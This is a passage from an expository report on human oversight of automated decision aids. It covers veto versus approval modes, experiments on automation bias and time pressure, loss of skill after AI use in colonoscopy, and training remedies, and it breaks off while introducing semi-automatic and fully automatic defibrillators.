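The formulas also treat the quantities as independent, but in practice a change in one often shifts another. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust in a warning system and made them slower to brake, so a higher *f* can lower *r*. Working faster may also make a reviewer less careful. Suppose the reviewer hurries and answers every proposal in time, but stops only a fifth of the needless actions instead of half. The loss in veto mode rises from 2.05 to 2.42, and the firm would be safer without her. The formula for veto mode also assumes that the action still helps after the wait. If ransomware destroys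 the shared drive before the veto window closes, that counts as a miss, whatever the tool's detection rate.

Another simplification understates the reviewer's value. In the formulas, she sees only the tool's proposals, so she never catches a case that the tool missed. A real analyst might learn of one from colleagues whose files won't open. If she caught half of the tool's misses in time, the loss in each semi-automated mode would fall by 0.25, which would make veto mode slightly safer than full automation (2.28 against 2.30) even with the biased reviewer in the third row of the table.

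It is doubtful that she would catch half. In an experiment that Inagaki describes, twenty students drove with cruise control that alerted them whenever the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. After seven trials with correct alerts, the system failed to give one, and the students were significantly late to respond. They had come to use the alert to judge whether they needed to brake.

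Unforeseen cases are a more serious problem because past records do not contain them. Suppose a software update makes every computer in the firm rewrite its files on the same night. The tool could disconnect all of them within a minute. An average over past cases would not reflect this risk, and the harm would be far greater than that of the same number of separate needless disconnections, since the firm could not work at all. An analyst would probably see that something was wrong with the tool. This is a strong reason to have a person who can stop it, although she would still need to act within the minute.

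The security team answers for missed infections and the accounts department loses working hours to disconnections, so they are unlikely to agree on *M* and *F*. But some disagreements don't affect the choice. With the starting figures, someone who thinks a needless disconnection is twice as bad as a missed infection and someone who thinks it is four times as bad should both prefer veto mode to approval mode. Expected value is only one standard, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss others. A cautious designer might choose the arrangement with the least bad worst outcome, even if it does more harm on average.

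### Should a person decide whatever the arithmetic?

Some people think that certain decisions belong to a person even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. In aviation this view is called *human-centred automation*, which Inagaki traces to Woods (1989) and Billings (1997). Its central principle is that a person must keep final authority over the automation. Approval mode satisfies this principle, but veto mode violates it because the tool can act without anybody's agreement. According to Sheridan, whom Inagaki quotes, a National Research Council committee agreed after much debate that in air traffic control, machines could and should do most of the gathering and analysing of information, while human controllers should make the decisions with the help of certain aids.

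Inagaki accepts the principle as reasonable but denies that it always holds. He cites Rouse's 1988 argument that when people most need an aid, they "will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Someone with enough time and attention to supervise the machine could probably have done the task without it. In the last moment before V1, insisting that the pilot decide mostly gives her the chance to make a fatal mistake.

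The objection also has a moral form, which this reply doesn't address. On this view, letting a machine choose whom to kill wrongs the victim even if the machine errs less often than soldiers do, because no person weighed the victim's life or can be held responsible for the decision. Someone who holds this view can accept the whole calculation and still reject the conclusion.

Requiring a person's approval doesn't provide a considered human decision if the reviewer has no time to read the proposal. People who want such a decision may have to place it earlier, when a commander decides whether and where to switch the system on, and against what kinds of target. Those who think a person should decide each case can fairly answer that approving a class of cases in advance is not the same as judging the one that occurs.

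People who consider a needless action intolerable should also be wary of relying on approval mode to prevent one. In the formulas, their view makes *F* enormously larger than *M*. Approval mode then has a lower expected loss than veto mode, but a reviewer who stops half of the needless actions still lets the other half through, so having no such tool at all gives the lowest expected loss. An army considering whether to buy a weapon that selects its own targets can accept that conclusion, but a ship's crew facing an incoming missile would find it much harder to accept, because a missed action would also lead to deaths.

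## How does automation bias weaken a person's check?

Automation bias weakens a person's check by lowering *c*, the share of needless actions she stops when she answers in time. In the earlier cost example, a large enough fall in *c* made veto mode more harmful than full automation. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured something close to *c* by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

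### How the habit forms

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, set out an influential model of the process, which one of the analyst's night shifts can illustrate.

An alert marked "ransomware" appears before she has looked at anything. Without it, she would have needed to read the log and the backup schedule to form a view. Now she has an answer, and reading them could only confirm or overturn it. The phone is ringing and three other alerts are waiting. This one looks settled, so she turns her attention to the others. She opens one source where she used to open three, or glances at the schedule without taking in what it shows. She approves the disconnection, and the alert turns out to be correct, as most are.

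Skipping the check saved her two minutes and had no bad consequences for her, so she is more likely to skip it next time. Parasuraman and Manzey describe this feedback loop, which reverses when the tool visibly fails and the person loses trust in it. A good tool rarely fails visibly. If it is wrong once in two hundred alerts and she handles twenty a night, she works ten nights on average between errors, and she may never hear about the ones she misses.

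In this model, omission and commission errors both happen because a person has stopped looking at the evidence. She will miss problems the tool doesn't flag and act on its false alarms. How far her attention shifts depends on how reliable the tool has been, how much she trusts technology and herself, and how much other work she has.

People can also differ in how they use the aid's answer. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a computational model to estimate how far people treated an aid as an adviser and how far its signal triggered their response more directly. Participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task. They were more accurate than people working by hand when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

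### Skitka and Mosier's experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much of the early work on automation bias, in collaboration with NASA. Skitka's final report to the agency, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

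Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by checking those.

| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | does not apply | 3.92 |
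| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. (Another figure in Skitka's report implies 35 per cent instead of 41.) Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

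The students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, because it helped them with the 88 of 100 events that it announced correctly. They averaged 88.67 correct responses, while a student who obeyed the aid blindly would have scored 88. On average they noticed or resisted 5.64 of its 12 errors but mishandled 4.97 of its 88 correct announcements, so their own judgement added less than one correct response per hundred events.

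The results only partly fit Parasuraman and Manzey's model. If the aid had freed the students' attention for other work, they should have followed the moving target better, but they didn't, and they found the task just as difficult. Students who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. They answered after the flights, though, and may have been explaining their own lapses. Salat cites 2012 work by Berberian and colleagues in which people's sense of responsibility fell as the automation became more autonomous, which makes the students' explanation more plausible.

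In another of Skitka's experiments, students who flew in pairs did not do significantly better than students who flew alone. The experiment had 144 students, with 48 crews of each kind. In the pairs, the pilot worked the controls, and the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Across all the crews, the students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (31 per cent) and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions (54 per cent).

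Two people who rely on the same aid don't make independent errors, because its failures affect both of them at once. If their errors were independent and each overlooked 31 per cent of the events, the pair would overlook only about 10 per cent. Each person may also make less effort because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. A related simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no single pilots for comparison. A firm that requires two signatures on every alert may therefore gain very little from the second person.

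### Does time pressure make it worse?

Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, but a reviewer who has to read through a log may not have time to check. Cummings (2004) argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* that time pressure can make the bias worse. Once a computer has offered a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it, and a deadline can make them even less likely to look.

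Cummings therefore advised against high levels of automation in air traffic control and military command, where conditions change quickly and no aid is perfectly reliable. She preferred designs that keep the operator actively involved. That advice is hard to follow when a decision is needed sooner than the operator can respond. She based her argument on earlier research and accidents and did not run an experiment on time pressure.

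In a later experiment of this kind, reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, mostly MIT students, five minutes to plan which missiles to assign to which missions. In one version of the task, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. Participants could ask the software for a plan, which would meet all the firm requirements but was usually not the best possible. The odds of asking for it doubled under time pressure (95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.42), and participants' overall performance did not change significantly.

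Using an aid more often is not in itself automation bias, since the software's plan was a reasonable place to start. The best performer under time pressure asked for the plan and then changed a pair of assignments.

Rice and colleagues also found that people depend more on automation when they are rushed, in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). Rice, Keller and colleagues found the same in a similar study, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009). In that study, participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an aid, and the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure were more likely to go along with the aid, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was poor.

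Time pressure can improve people's performance with a reliable aid because they overrule it less. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, summarise earlier work in which people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they complied and did at least as well as the aid. In Tunstall and Rice's own experiment, the benefit of time pressure was smaller when the targets were easy to find. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, an experiment with 72 students, the aid was right 95 per cent of the time, so a student in a hurry could hardly do better than agree with it.

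Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could be a way to get people to use reliable automation more. It might work, but a person who performs better because she has stopped disagreeing with the automation is no longer much of a check on it.

Rieger and Manzey (2022) found no such benefit in two experiments on luggage screening. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. Some worked by hand, and the others had an aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before they inspected the image, and time pressure reduced performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came after their own inspection but before their final decision, and time pressure reduced performance only among those working by hand. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the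 aid would have done alone.

In the most recent of these studies, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave 28 pathology experts a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, and then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Because the AI round always came second, practice could explain some of the improvement.

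Rosbach and colleagues identified cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. They counted a case when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of this threshold but the expert moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent, with 19 cases in each time condition. In another 29 assessments, correct AI advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. Switching to the AI's side therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the AI made the estimates more accurate on average.

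The countdown made the experts rely more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for an expert who keeps her own estimate, to 1, for one who adopts the AI's. An expert who first said 20 per cent, saw an AI estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In the cases of automation bias, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. But each of these averages comes from 19 widely scattered cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

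The experts' 7 per cent and the 65 per cent of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed measure different things. Skitka counted only the occasions when the aid gave a wrong instruction. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, which lowers their rate because this kind of error was impossible when the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start.

### What could explain the different results?

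Rosbach and colleagues cite the luggage experiments as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. The accuracy results are consistent with this, since people who deferred to a highly reliable aid should have lost little accuracy when they had less time. But the results don't prove it, because a person can lose accuracy in several ways at once.

These results may conflict with Rice's because the time pressure differed in severity. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, describe the pressure in Rice's experiments as "extreme". Someone who has no time to inspect an image can rely only on the aid's answer. With 4.5 seconds, she can form her own impression and may prefer it to the aid's advice. Tunstall and Rice's finding about easy targets fits this explanation, because a rushed person depends less on the aid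 when the target is easy.

The quality of the aid also matters. Rieger and colleagues had 45 novices search luggage images by moving a small window across them with a mouse, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. In half of the trials, they had an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time. Participants with less time detected fewer weapons, and when there was no weapon, they also uncovered less of the image before deciding. The aid made performance worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its moderate reliability, so relying on it more would not have helped.

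The studies also measure different things: whether strike planners asked for help, how far pathologists moved their estimates, and whether luggage screeners answered yes or no. A person can become more dependent by one measure without changing by another. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) calls it an open question how people respond to AI assistance under time pressure. The results so far give a designer reason to expect more reliance when a deadline prevents people from judging for themselves, but much less reason to expect it when they can still learn something from a quick look.

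### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automating more of a task can make people worse at handling failures, even if it gives them more time to check. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that with more automation, people performed better in routine operation and tended to have a lower workload. When the automation failed, they performed worse, and they were also less aware of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

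The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Approval mode and veto mode are both past that point, because the tool has already chosen what to do. An aid that only organised the evidence would leave the analyst better prepared for when it fails, but slower the rest of the time.

*The absence of degree of automation trade-offs in complex work settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find this trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

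Professional operators might escape the lumberjack effect because they have written procedures, colleagues and many instruments that do not depend on the automation, while a student in a laboratory may have a single screen. But experiments with professional crews are expensive and usually small, so they can easily miss a real effect. The lumberjack effect is well supported for simple tasks, but a designer of a complex system should test for it instead of assuming that it will appear.

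### When people ignore a correct alarm

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a tool that is right. Frequent false alarms encourage this, and even an accurate tool can produce many of them when real problems are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 computers are infected. A tool flags 19 of these and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 healthy ones, an error rate of 5 per cent. Only 28 per cent of its 68 alerts are real.

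An analyst who dismissed every alert would be right 72 per cent of the time but would miss every infection the tool had found. If she took a random 28 per cent of the alerts seriously, to match the share that are real, she would catch about five of the 19 infections. To do better she has to look at the evidence, and long experience of false alarms makes that feel like a waste of time. Drivers in a study by Abe and colleagues also responded more slowly after false alarms.

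A less sensitive tool would give fewer false alarms but miss more infections, so the analyst could no longer rely on it when it gave no warning. The luggage-screening aid that Rieger and colleagues used shows why she should judge warnings and all-clears separately. In every block of 60 images, half of which contained a weapon, 8 of the aid's 37 warnings were false alarms, but only 1 of its 23 all-clears missed a weapon. A screener who came to distrust the aid in general would check too many of the all-clears and too few of the warnings.

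People also reject advice from tools that have not given repeated false alarms. Some of the strike planners refused to use the automation because they did not know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. Several others said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The pathologists were often reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their own, whether the AI was right or wrong. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

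Not everybody over-relies on an aid that makes mistakes. In Skitka's experiment with one-person and two-person crews, 51 per cent of the participants missed at least one unannounced event, so nearly half noticed all six. The average miss rate of 31 per cent therefore combines a group who missed nothing with another who missed more than half. A firm that knows only its reviewers' average *c* may not realise that some of them catch almost every error and others almost none.

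### Which remedies help, and how much time do they take?

In the crew experiment, Skitka tested the quickest remedy, which is to remind people to check. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction for half of the participants made no difference to their errors, and telling participants that they must verify each instruction did not significantly improve their performance either. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but it did not help them notice unannounced events.

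Showing the evidence behind a recommendation, which researchers call making the aid more *transparent*, gives the reviewer something to check. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, write that transparency can make people use automation more accurately. But a reviewer under a deadline may not have time to read the extra information. In the pathology experiment, the screen showed which cells the AI had detected and gave examples to explain its reasoning, yet the experts still moved towards the AI's estimates when these were wrong. The experiment had no group that saw only the AI's estimate, so it can't show whether the evidence helped.

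Another possibility is to show the aid's advice only some of the time, so that the reviewer gets used to judging for herself, but this could backfire. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* cites a 2022 study by Noti and Chen in which people relied more on AI assistance when they saw it less often. That study did not put people under explicit time pressure, so a deadline could change the result.

Asking for the person's judgement before showing the advice has better evidence behind it. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, this was the arrangement in which time pressure did not harm the performance of people who had an aid. It also requires the most work of any remedy, because the reviewer has to inspect every case as if she had no aid. There is no time for it in the ransomware example.

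Even when a reviewer has more time, forming her own judgement first can do more harm than good. In the earlier queueing example, a reviewer with nine cases an hour answered 86 per cent of them in time. If this extra step lengthens her average review from 4 minutes to 5, she answers only 63 per cent in time. With the starting figures from the cost example, the extra minute is worthwhile in veto mode only if she then stops at least 59 per cent of needless actions instead of 50. In approval mode it is never worthwhile. Even if it made her judgement perfect, the expected loss per case would rise from about 3 to about 4, because many more correct proposals would not be answered in time.

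## Do skill and training make a semi-automated tool safer?

Skill makes a semi-automated tool safer if it lets the reviewer recognise a wrong answer before time runs out. Training that only teaches reviewers to check more thoroughly can do harm. In the last example, the extra minute of checking did harm, and a more skilled reviewer might not need that minute.

### Three kinds of skill

"Skill" can mean at least three things. *Knowledge of the task* means being able to do the tool's job, such as telling ransomware from a backup by reading a log. *Knowledge of the tool's limits* means knowing what the tool tends to get wrong, for example that it confuses backups with ransomware, or that a car's steering system can't cope with roadworks. *Recent practice* means having done the task without the tool recently enough to do it quickly.

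An analyst can have one of these without the others. An analyst who joined the firm last week after ten years elsewhere knows ransomware but not this tool. One who has supervised the tool for five years may know both and still be slow, because she has hardly read a raw log in that time.

To catch an error in seconds, an operator has to see that the tool's answer is wrong almost as soon as she sees the case. That takes knowledge of the task, kept fresh by practice. Knowing the tool's limits helps her decide which alerts to check, but it can't replace checking them. For example, she may know that one in three alerts between 2 and 3 a.m. is really a backup, but she still has to work out which ones are. If she doesn't have time to read the log, she can only guess.

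### Does it help to know about AI?

General knowledge of AI is a weaker form of knowing the tool's limits, and reliance does not steadily rise or fall as that knowledge grows. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice images with feedback, each person saw ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden, and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whom the experimenters described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Chance determined whether the advice was right.

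Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, experience with the technology and how much they had heard about it. When people received AI advice, their estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent at the lowest score, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest score. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate their understanding. On this account, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those who know the most judge it better.

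The fall at the upper end is less certain than the rise. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the estimate for the highest scores depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The percentages also measure reliance rather than error, and someone who rarely changes an answer avoids bad advice but also misses good corrections. There is some evidence that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to change an answer. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

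Most participants knew very little about the task. With no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice images, and guessing would have given 2.5. People with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got every practice image wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, which is sensible for people who are bad at the task. The stated time limit applied only to the first answer, not to the choice of whether to change it, so the experiment didn't measure how well people check advice in seconds.

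Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier images, which participants could check against a guide, the cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to wrong AI advice, and the civilians 18 per cent. (The paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower because they also count trials in which the advice was right.)

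West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but that teaching may not explain the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice images right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. They also took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. In a statistical model that included all of these people, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets made a difference, but it could have been their military training, their motivation or the kind of person who applies.

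Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice as often as civilians did, in about 45 per cent of trials. They read this as a sign that training against one error does not affect the other. But their count of 516 cadet trials looks too high. It is about the same as the total number of easier images that cadets saw with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 images × 4 of the 9 conditions = 524), so it seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to change it.

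### Experts stop looking too

Knowing the task well doesn't reliably protect people from complacency or automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this complacency. The review also found automation bias in both groups, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

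Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder had pilots deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. When the aid was right, pilots who had it made many more correct decisions than pilots without it. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots without it, mainly because they followed its recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with an aid that recommended a response than with one that only named the type of icing.

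The pilots had evidence that didn't depend on the aid, and they didn't need to open a log or call up another screen to see it. This is close to the best case for a human check under time pressure, yet the check still often failed. An expert sees more in the evidence than a novice would, but only if she pays attention to it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation also removes the practice people need to maintain their skills. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants in which machines ran the process and a person stood by for emergencies. She argued that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

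Experienced operators bring a process's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has only watched a machine for years may control it no better than a beginner. If she takes over and the output swings up and down, she can't easily tell whether the machine is faulty or she has misjudged the adjustments. She usually takes over because something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual.

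Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, because later generations would lack that experience.

The problem grows as the tool improves. Suppose an analyst once handled 4,000 alerts a year by hand. If a tool deals with all but one in 200, she handles 20 a year, and if it improves to all but one in 2,000, she handles two. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which conflicts with a firm's aim if it bought the tool to save on staff.

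Even a well-practised person needs to know what the process is doing when she takes over. Before automation, some operators came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who takes over from a failed machine doesn't have that time, and she can't make up for it by watching the screen all day. Bainbridge cites experiments, going back to Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a log to stay alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

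### How much skill do people lose?

In the laboratory, people can have trouble returning to manual work after using an aid for a short time. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, this happened to students whose aid had both diagnosed the faults and carried out the repairs. The students were new to the task, so the result may reflect skill they failed to build more than skill they lost.

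Two studies of colonoscopy provide better evidence about experienced professionals. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system, which they used on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage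 points (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This looks like a benefit when compared with days without AI in the same months, but not when compared with the period before the AI arrived. If an aid has already made people worse at working alone, a trial that compares their work with and without it over the same months could overstate how much it helps.

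The Polish study can't establish that AI caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. If so, their attention had declined more than their ability, and practice alone might not restore their attention.

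The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct study of skill loss from AI in medicine. A later trial in Norway had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

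| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The trial could have missed a modest change, especially among the less experienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

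Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Skill may therefore drop while people rely on a tool and recover once they stop using it. The Polish case is more relevant to emergency takeovers, because an operator whose tool suddenly fails was relying on it until that moment.

Neither study involved a decision that a person had to make in seconds. The Norwegian doctors typically spent 9 or 10 minutes inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument. A skill that depends on fast, precise timing might fade earlier or later than the ability to spot a growth, and detection rates can't show which.

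### Practising with a tool that fails

Trainers can let people experience the tool's errors before the errors matter. Manzey and colleagues summarise two 2008 experiments that used a simulated life-support system like the one in their own study. An aid diagnosed each fault, and at some point it gave a wrong diagnosis. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21 per cent of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and in the one by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75 per cent did. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly against the system's readings. Only a minority of the participants who had checked everything they needed to followed it. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, had a stronger tendency to check too little.

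Seeing the tool fail therefore seems to change whether people check. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that the aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experiences with it. A few planted failures might offset the effect of many uneventful shifts, at least for a while. They are better kept to practice sessions because, as Bainbridge warned, operators will stop trusting a system if someone deliberately makes it fail more often at work.

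More checking doesn't prevent every commission error. Manzey and colleagues identify people who check too little, people who discount evidence against the tool's advice, and people who look straight at that evidence without taking it in. Practice with failures most directly addresses too little checking, and it is harder to see how such practice would help someone who opens the right reading but misses what it shows. This may be why the 2010 review concluded that training doesn't prevent automation bias, even though some training reduces it.

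Omission errors, in which a person misses a problem the tool didn't flag, may be harder to train away than commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. The training in Skitka's crew experiment reduced only commission errors. Her participants heard an explanation but did not practise, so the result might not carry over to training with real failures. Even then, omission errors may be harder to prevent, because nothing prompts a person to check when the tool gives no instruction.

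Checking the aid's diagnoses in these experiments also took time. In the life-support task, a participant had to open two to four readings one after another to verify a diagnosis, and the repair that followed took a minute. Someone with five seconds couldn't have done this, no matter how well she had learned to distrust the aid.

### What can training change when time is short?

Training can make a reviewer more accurate, faster, or both, but it can also make her more accurate by slowing her down. With the starting figures from the earlier example, she answers 60 per cent of proposals in time and stops half of the needless actions among them. The tool acting alone causes a loss of 2.30.

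| Effect of training | Veto mode | Approval mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 5.13 |
| She stops 80% of needless actions, at the same speed | 1.72 | 4.80 |
| She answers 90% in time, with the same accuracy | 1.92 | 2.69 |
| She stops 80% and answers 90% in time | 1.43 | 2.20 |
| She stops 80% but answers only 30% in time | 2.01 | 7.40 |

In approval mode, speed matters far more than accuracy, because most of the harm comes from correct proposals that nobody answers. Training that makes her careful and slow (the last row) barely helps in veto mode and does great harm in approval mode. Approval mode becomes safer than the tool alone only if she becomes both faster and more accurate.

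Practice can make operators' responses to some failures both fast and accurate. Bainbridge thought that operators could "buy time" with responses they had practised until they were almost automatic. They need to practise often on a realistic simulator, because people can't learn fast, accurate reactions on a crude one. Trainers can also prepare them this way only for the kinds of failure they have anticipated. Operators can practise general strategies for unfamiliar faults, but applying a strategy requires thinking, and Bainbridge observed that people, though impressive problem solvers, are less effective under time pressure.

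If a response is fixed enough to drill, a machine can often carry it out faster than a person. Drilling people makes most sense where they can perceive something the machine can't. Even then, they don't always act on what they perceive. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots could feel the aircraft, but many still followed the aid.

For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response rather than training, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

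Knowing the tool's limits is most useful before the time budget starts to run. An analyst who learns on Friday afternoon that the tool mistakes backups for ransomware has hours to tell it when the backup will run, or to put the payroll server in a different mode for the night. The same knowledge would be of little use to her in the forty seconds after an alert.

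## What happens when untrained people use automatic and semi-automatic defibrillators?

Public defibrillators have to be usable by people with no training. Some models come in both semi-automatic and fully automatic versions, so researchers can give the two versions to similar people and measure the effect of requiring the user to press a button to deliver the shock. Few other tools allow such a direct comparison.

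### How a defibrillator decides

In many cardiac arrests, the heart's electrical signals become chaotic and the heart quivers instead of pumping. Doctors call this ventricular fibrillation. An electric shock can restore a coordinated rhythm, but it doesn't help a heart that has no electrical activity, and a heart that is beating normally doesn't need one.

An automated external defibrillator (AED) determines whether a patient's heart rhythm calls for a shock. The rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's bare chest, and everybody stops touching the patient while the device reads the rhythm through the pads. According to *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support* (Smyth, van Goor and colleagues, 2025), a shock is right for two rhythms, ventricular fibrillation and a very fast rhythm that produces no pulse.

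Semi-automatic and fully automatic AEDs differ in the last step. A semi-automatic AED charges itself, and a recorded voice tells the rescuer to press a button. This is approval mode, so if nobody presses the button, the patient gets no shock. A fully automatic AED plays a warning that a shock is coming and then delivers it. With either version, a person still has to decide first that someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally needs the device.

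An untrained rescuer can't read a heart rhythm, so she can't check a semi-automatic AED's diagnosis before she presses the shock button. But she can see whether anybody is touching the patient, which the device can't detect. Some doctors therefore worried that fully automatic AEDs, which deliver the shock without a button press, would shock rescuers and bystanders.

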